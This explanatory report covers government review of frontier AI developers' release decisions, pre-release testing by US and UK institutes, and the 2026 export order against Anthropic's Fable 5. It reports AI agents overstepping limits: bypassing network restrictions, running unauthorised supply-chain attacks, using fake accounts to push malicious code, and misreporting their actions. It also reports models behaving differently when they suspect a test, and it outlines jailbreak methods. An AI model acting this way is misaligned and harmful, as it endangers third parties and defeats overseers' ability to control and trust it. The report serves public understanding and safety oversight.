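# Government-linked review of frontier AI developers' release and investment decisions

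## Which decisions are reviewed, by whom, and with what force

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that train such models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, are called frontier developers. In government-linked review, a state-linked body examines a major decision by one of these companies, usually before the company carries it out. The body may be a ministry, agency, testing institute, law officer, state fund or anything else that acts for or answers to a government. Some of these bodies can only read what the company sends them, while others can forbid or reverse the decision.

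Settled arrangements are still uncommon. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey of 24 countries by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable means of limiting risk and controlling deployment. The survey relies on public information up to the end of August 2026, and the American arrangement is partly secret, so the count may be incomplete.

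### The decisions

The earliest decision about a model is whether to train it. A large training run occupies much of a company's computing power for months and produces the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, and a thief can copy them before any release, which is one reason to start review early. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that until recently governments learned of a new model only when the company announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists, so rules about training mostly use the number of computing operations as a rough measure of danger.

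Companies often use their models internally before anyone else does. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often work with versions that comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to alter code or start training runs, which no customer's version has. Customers, journalists and competitors don't see this internal use, but it can lead to harm. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A reviewer who looked only at releases would have had no reason to examine those evaluations.

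Release means giving people outside the developer access to the model, whether through a limited preview, a paid service or downloadable weights. These forms differ most in how easily the company can reverse them. It can close a preview quickly and shut down a service with some disruption to customers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. OpenAI staged a release as a precaution as early as 2019, with GPT-2, to give people time to assess each version, as the British defence institute RUSI notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

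Sending a model abroad falls under export controls, which forbid sending goods, software or technology to foreigners without a government licence. These controls can apply even when nothing crosses a border. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, and according to RUSI the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer, so the export order in effect determined whether the models were released at all.

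The remaining decisions concern the company more than any single model: raising capital, selling the business, changing its legal form, and building data centres. A new owner may gain influence over later releases or access to the model weights. A data centre limits how large a model the company can train there, and it is hard to hide. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 might draw five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply.

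### Who normally decides, and why outsiders want a say

Management makes most of these decisions, and the board makes or oversees the largest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's own safety policy, under which senior leaders review a report on the model's safeguards as part of a go/no-go decision on release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Anthropic needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without a financial stake in the company, if it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to existing risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. All these people owe their positions to the company or its founding documents, and none is accountable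 to the public.

The usual economic case for giving outsiders a say is that the developer keeps the profit while other people bear much of the harm. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 specialists, argued that developers rush and spend too little on safety because they stand to gain trillions of dollars but would never pay for a catastrophe large enough to end human control. Competition makes this worse. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that any company can slow itself down but none can slow the others, so a careful company loses ground without making the world much safer. A mandatory wait would change that calculation, but only if it bound every serious competitor, including those in other countries.

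The other argument is that a frontier developer knows its test results, near misses and next model, while the public knows only what the company publishes. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another but wants something different and knows more than the other can observe. Review can narrow that gap, but Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that it also creates a second one, because the reviewer depends on the company for information and expertise, and outsiders can hardly tell whether the reviewer is doing its job. The reviewer may also have aims other than safety. When OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request in June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

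### The reviewers

State-linked reviewers have different jobs, and several may review the same model. Testing institutes look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and usually give advice. The American institute is the Commerce Department's CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, and the British one is the AI Security Institute. Security agencies focus on what an attacker could do with a model and what their own side could do with it first. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough at cyber operations to count as covered frontier models. Developers may offer the government early access to these models.

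Export authorities try to keep technology from adversaries. In the United States, the Commerce Department does this work, so the department that gives developers technical feedback can also cut off their foreign users.

Market regulators enforce general duties on everyone who sells in their territory. The European Commission's AI Office may demand documents and evaluate models itself under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, but RUSI reports that developers hesitate to give it access because it is a regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and applies rules for public AI services in China.

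Law officers can review developers' decisions under company and charity law. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions from OpenAI before letting it move away from its old nonprofit-controlled structure. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions, one of which requires directors to consider only the company's mission, and no shareholder's financial interest, when they decide on safety and security. Investment-screening bodies examine foreign investment for risks to national security. A state can also gain a say by buying a stake, sometimes with a golden share, which lets it veto specified decisions however small its stake.

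### The ladder of force

What a reviewer is for says little about what it can do. Five degrees of force cover nearly every arrangement:

- Notification is a duty to tell the reviewer of a decision. The company need not wait or listen.
- Consultation is a duty to ask for the reviewer's opinion before deciding. The opinion does not bind the company.
- Consultation with standstill adds a fixed period during which the company may not carry out the decision.
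- A consent right, or veto, lets the reviewer stop the decision by withholding agreement.
- An order to withdraw obliges the company to undo what it has already done.

One reviewer may hold several of these powers and use the milder ones first. Bank supervisors, for example, ask questions, then issue a warning, then order the bank to freeze a product or raise more capital. According to the theory of responsive regulation, the mild steps work only while the company believes that severe ones may follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss bank Credit Suisse as a cautionary example. The national supervisor had broad powers, used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They conclude that the outside evaluators AI companies have begun to invite in are no substitute for a supervisor, because evaluators can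 inspect and publish but have no power to stop a company from acting.

An arrangement's place on this ladder can also differ between law and practice. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a request, which it could legally have refused. But the request came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products is poorly placed to refuse. For this reason, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the American framework as de facto licensing, although Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement.

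### Five parts of a review

Comparing reviews requires looking separately at five parts: the trigger that brings a decision under review, how much information the reviewer sees, the timetable, the output, and the sanction for a company that goes ahead regardless. A weakness in one part can make the others ineffective. California's law on frontier models, for instance, covers models that a developer uses "extensively" in-house, but Kwon and Casper point out that it does not define the word, so the company largely judges for itself whether the trigger applies. A federal bill of September 2025 would let officials demand code, data and weights, but the officials would first have to know which company to ask.

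In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) distinguishes a process from mere official discretion by its published thresholds, limited timelines, legible outcomes and accountability. De Mooy considers security a poor excuse for not publishing thresholds. American export rules have for decades published the encryption strength or processor performance at which they apply, while officials kept their assessment methods secret.

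In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes its own tests of a new model on 1 May, sends the reviewer a complete file the same day, and plans to sell access from 15 May. The model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. On 12 May the reviewer replies that the model needs a stronger filter against requests for help with attacks. The developer's engineers say they need three weeks to build one, until 2 June. If there is a standstill, it lasts 30 days.

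| Rung | Earliest lawful release | What the reviewer's objection changes |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 15 May, as planned | Nothing in law; the only possible breach is a late or false filing |
| Consultation | 15 May, as planned | The developer may ignore it, but a written warning now exists |
| Consultation with standstill | 31 May | The developer may still ignore it once the period ends |
| Consent right | When the reviewer agrees, so 2 June or later | The developer must build the filter or persuade the reviewer |
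| Order to withdraw | 15 May, as planned | The reviewer can make the developer cut off customers who have begun to rely on the model |

Under plain consultation, the developer would lose 18 days of sales by adding the filter, from 15 May to 2 June. Under a standstill, it would lose only two days, because the model cannot go on sale before 31 May anyway. A standstill may therefore lead the developer to add the filter even though the reviewer cannot require it. If the model was already safe, the standstill delays sales by 16 days, from 15 May to 31 May, without making anyone safer.

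The effect of a consent right depends heavily on what happens if the reviewer does not respond. If the rule treats an unanswered file as approved after 30 days, an overworked reviewer will let models through without a decision, whereas treating it as refused would delay releases. The date on which the clock starts also matters, because a reviewer that may declare a file incomplete can restart the 30 days at will. The last row of the table assumes that the developer offers the model as a hosted service. If the developer had published the weights on 15 May, an order in June could do little more than stop further distribution from the developer's own site.

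### From promises to reporting duties, 2023–2025

Governments began with weak forms of review. On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (Associated Press via PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, 2023). The companies promised internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that an accompanying document limited this promise to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which excluded every model already on sale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises the commitments for having no legislative basis and no check beyond the companies' own reports.

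Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 turned part of this into a legal duty. Relying on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, it directed the Commerce Department to require developers to report planned training runs, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. The text in the Federal Register (2023) set a provisional trigger of 10²⁶ computing operations, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the training threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or under twelve days. In the terms used above, the reporting section was a notification requirement. It had a clear trigger and required a good deal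 of information, but it contained no waiting period and no power to refuse.

Days later, at Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a joint declaration on AI safety, and at the Seoul summit in 2024 sixteen companies pledged to publish the levels of risk at which they would take further precautions. The first American testing agreements came on 29 August 2024. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI would each give the institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to major new models before and after release, and that the institute would offer feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these memoranda were not legally binding.

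That September, Belfield outlined how the reporting duty might expand. It could first require a risk assessment before each large training run, and eventually perhaps official approval. High-risk models could also have to pass a check before release. But President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the reporting duty rested, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House confirmed to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The testing institute continued under a new name, with a mandate that put more emphasis on national security.

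Legislatures imposed the next duties. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law on 29 September, and New York's followed in December. According to Kwon and Casper, both state laws require confidential risk summaries but do not require companies to hand over the underlying test data. Both also require incident reports, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

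## Pre-release testing by government institutes

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly test frontier models before public release, but neither has a legal right to see an unreleased model or the power to stop a release.

### The agreements

CAISI works through agreements with individual companies. On 5 May 2026, its parent agency, NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST had also renegotiated OpenAI's and Anthropic's August 2024 agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), every major American frontier developer now takes part.

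The administration has not disclosed the detailed terms of the agreements. According to NIST, they cover testing before and after release, and joint research. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have carried out the request. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies take part through a taskforce called TRAINS. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, it draws on the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Its stated focus is cyber, biological and chemical risk.

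By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not report how many flaws CAISI had found or how many of those flaws developers had fixed, so the results are hard to judge.

AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI passes its findings to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards before a wider release, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The institute covers much the same misuse risks as CAISI but has published more work on loss of control, meaning models that act outside the limits people set for them.

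### GPT-5.5, from access to release

OpenAI had both institutes test GPT-5.5 before releasing it in spring 2026. The company reports in the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, that it gave each institute one version representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI tested the model's cyber and biological abilities. AISI tested its cyber abilities and, separately, whether AISI staff could get around its cyber safeguards.

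CAISI tested GPT-5.5 on hacking puzzles and a benchmark for discovering software vulnerabilities, where it did better than earlier GPT models. CAISI's experts then probed the model by hand, starting with the launch version and switching to the less restricted one after a refusal. They saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, in finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and choosing targets. OpenAI's summary of this cyber work contains no scores.

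In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of expert-level puzzles when given five tries at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error were 12.9 and 19.8 percentage points, so some of the gap may be chance. AISI also ran the model in a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed it. AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once it had access. However, the range lacked the kinds of defensive tools many real companies use, and GPT-5.5 failed on a second range that imitates an industrial control system.

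In six hours of expert work, AISI developed a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that doesn't need redesigning for each request. It worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration fault in the version it sent back kept AISI from checking whether the final set-up was effective. The launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that other outside testers had found and verified.

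OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient, and the company released the model. AISI had no say in that decision. If it had held a consent right, it could have insisted on a working version and a second test, which might have delayed the release by only a few days.

### What testing has changed

Developers respond when testers break their safeguards. Before GPT-5.6 was released in the summer, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI patched them over several rounds of testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate every jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

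An outside attacker would probably need longer than AISI did, because AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could see the automatic filters' results in real time. OpenAI also argues that some universal jailbreak probably exists for any model, so the sensible aim is to make one hard to find and to catch the people who use it. It says the cyber safeguards on Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

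OpenAI reported that a jailbreak found by its own automated search at first succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks in a cyber benchmark, and on none after further changes. It gave no before-and-after figures for the jailbreaks AISI found, so the size of the improvement against them is unknown.

Safeguards have become harder to break over time. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Its reports to developers probably contributed to the increase, but developers also had their own testers and reasons to improve, and nobody has separated the effects.

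CAISI has fewer published findings than AISI. SecureWorld reports that CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic revealed two ways to bypass the company's safeguards, by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the request and by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic patched both. SecureWorld does not give success rates for either method. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported other vulnerabilities privately, particularly from classified tests.

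Findings about a model's own conduct have had less visible effect. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, AISI tested how often the model would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install. AISI ran the tests in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra's rate was 29.2%. When AISI explicitly limited the task to certain local systems, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

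OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway. This was not necessarily reckless, since the model's normal safeguards are designed to block such attacks, as AISI acknowledged. AISI added that monitoring and sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment) might also be necessary. A few weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of a similar weakness. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on accurately telling users what it had done. OpenAI based the decision on its internal tests, though AISI's findings may have made the company more attentive.

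The government itself can also give test results little weight. CAISI appears to have tested Fable within days of the export order that took it offline in June, and Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, says the order followed a jailbreak that another company had discovered outside the earlier safety evaluations and reported to officials.

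A developer may also skip a tester. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic released the model around the start of September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had done so. Only American organisations had access, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. Britain therefore went without a test of one of the most capable cyber models and had no legal power to demand one. Sexton and others want to make testing compulsory partly for this reason.

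### Too little time, too little money

The institutes usually have to test a model between its completion and its launch. For GPT-5.6, four private testing organisations received access on 3 June, 23 days before the limited preview and about five weeks before general release. Executive Order 14409 provides for government access of up to 30 days.

A short test can miss a model's abilities. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a cyber range on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it will fail all ten attempts of a test like AISI's about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Cutting that risk below 5% takes 29 attempts. Each of AISI's attempts on GPT-5.5 could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. More computing power would have allowed more attempts and more tokens for each.

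Some of this is recoverable, because both institutes keep testing after release and a developer can still patch a model that it runs on its own servers. Testers who have worked on a developer's earlier launches also start with knowledge of its safeguards. Neither helps much once a developer has published a model's weights.

Some tests are also too easy, and longer access would not fix that. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step company range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten.

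AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy. At the February rate, the ability it was meant to measure would have slightly more than doubled in that time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in just over five hours, and AISI said models had beaten it the first time the institute used it (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*). Once a model passes a test, the test can't measure how much further the model's abilities go, and AISI called these results a floor.

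CAISI has far less money for such work. It had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, according to the think tank IFP, which is also Sexton's source for the figure. That total includes a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million government loan spread over 2025 and 2026. The Associated Press report *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives only the regular annual allocation of $10 million, without the loan.

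The Associated Press and Transformer imply similar budgets for Britain's AISI, although they start from different figures for CAISI's. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI if CAISI has $10 million. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's $15 million, or a little under $90 million. AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

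IFP estimates that each technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year in total, so $15 million would pay for at most 43 people, with nothing left for computing. It estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the AI Action Plan, including $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were released.

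CAISI can do more with its budget by borrowing experts from other agencies, and Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Developers also pay for a lot of testing themselves. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. But a company that pays for its own tests also chooses them, and it can restrict or cut off a private evaluator's access if it dislikes the findings.

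### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's behavior is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be under evaluation. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, found clear signs of this in 22.1% of its samples from GPT-5.5, up from 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more such signs than for GPT-6 Astra. These figures cover only what models write down, so they may understate how often models suspect they are being tested.

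A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree over whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation. If the developer and the tester cannot settle this, a good result on such a test is weak grounds for approving a release.

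In July 2026, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts on two cyber ranges, with the developers' filters off. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's developer to accept it, but the developer refused. AISI shut the tests down within about an hour of a security alert and found no resulting harm. It says it has since strengthened its sandboxing and monitoring.

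Mythos 5 had often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reasoning excused its attacks, using simulated repeats of the evaluation. The researchers found that the model gave invalid reasons for thinking people were simulated, and that it frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This recommendation is a good answer to the doubts about GPT-6 Astra's 29.2%, but it doesn't help assess a model that passes.

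Testers rely heavily on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it has noticed a test, and that reasoning may become less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

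### Secrecy and closeness to the White House

CAISI used to publish some of its assessments, including a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks and one of its own. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing such reports. In August, Congress began asking why. One reason to keep some results secret is that a precise account of how to break a model's safeguards would help attackers, and OpenAI withholds such details too. AISI leaves them out but still publishes success rates and general descriptions. Without CAISI's reports, the public depends largely on developers' summaries of what CAISI found.

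CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he started, because of his ties to Anthropic. A tester should be independent of the companies it tests, but Burns had already given up his Anthropic equity, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

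That month two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry or the president's politics. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objects more broadly that the administration treats model safety as a matter for secret executive discretion. He argues that it should give public reasons for decisions that affect the public so much.

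Supporters say that closeness to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable decision supports their argument, because CAISI had the technical knowledge but people with better access to the president shaped the outcome. AISI also has close ties to political power, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer attributes AISI's greater influence across government partly to such links. But AISI still publishes findings that embarrass developers, and has even published an account of its own accident. CAISI's new reporting line is harder to defend while its reports remain unpublished, because outsiders could not tell if the White House had softened one.

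## How the United States came to clear model releases in 2026

At the start of 2026, American developers had no federal duty to tell the government about a model before releasing it. By July, both Anthropic and OpenAI had withheld their best models from general release while officials examined them. The change came through an executive order that asks developers to cooperate and an export-control directive that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic ten days later, rather than through a new law passed by Congress.

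### Mythos and the shelved draft

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and browsers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies so that they could patch their software before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added some 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies. Officials were therefore helping to choose the model's first users before any order gave them that role.

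Anthropic's caution did not keep such abilities out of general use for long. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), by 5 May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview and the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

The administration was divided over how strict to be. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft order would have made government vetting mandatory. In May, Trump abandoned a draft requesting access to models 90 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry and some of Trump's advisers, including the technology investor David Sacks, had lobbied against the draft as too burdensome. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the spring and planned to release GPT-5.6 in June, so a 90-day review could have lasted as long as the gap between the two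 versions.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review process. They were the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The Commerce Department, which houses both CAISI and the export-control bureau, had only a consulting role.

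Clause (a) calls for classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and for a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director designates these models after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn how close its model came to the threshold. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

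Under clause (b), a willing developer can ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", with protection for trade secrets. It can also work with the government to choose those partners, which are the organisations that get the model before the public does.

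Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release as news reports often suggest. A developer that opened its model to the government on 1 September might give it to partners on 1 October and to the public some time later. Section 3 does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. It also does not require the reviewers to produce a decision or a report, and it has no rule for a developer that goes ahead despite their objections.

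Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order also has no criteria for choosing partners. Early access is valuable because a bank that has the model a month before its competitors can find and repair weaknesses that they can't. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use this influence against companies it was in conflict with.

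Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer would have no claim under the order if the government took 40 days instead of 30. Section 3 is weaker than even a notification requirement, because a developer need not tell the government anything.

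### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the agencies had to finish the framework. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the version for general use, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cyber requests.

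Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic told the government about the launch several times and that the government did not object.

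Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

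Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, with no further details. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. By all these accounts, Anthropic received a legal order less than a day after first hearing the government's concern.

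The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, 2026). Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

The department calls this an "is-informed" letter and uses it to tell one company privately that it needs a licence the general rules don't require. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

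The rule on foreigners also cut Americans off from the models. The government treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even inside the United States, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian programmer in Seattle, just as it did for one in Toronto. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, which it did by about 10 p.m.

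Lutnick apparently intended the letter to take the models offline. According to a US official cited in Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick back after realising the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), whether export law reaches that far is disputed, and a customer with employees in Canada has sued.

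### The disputed jailbreak

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tried the same tasks on weaker models, and that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

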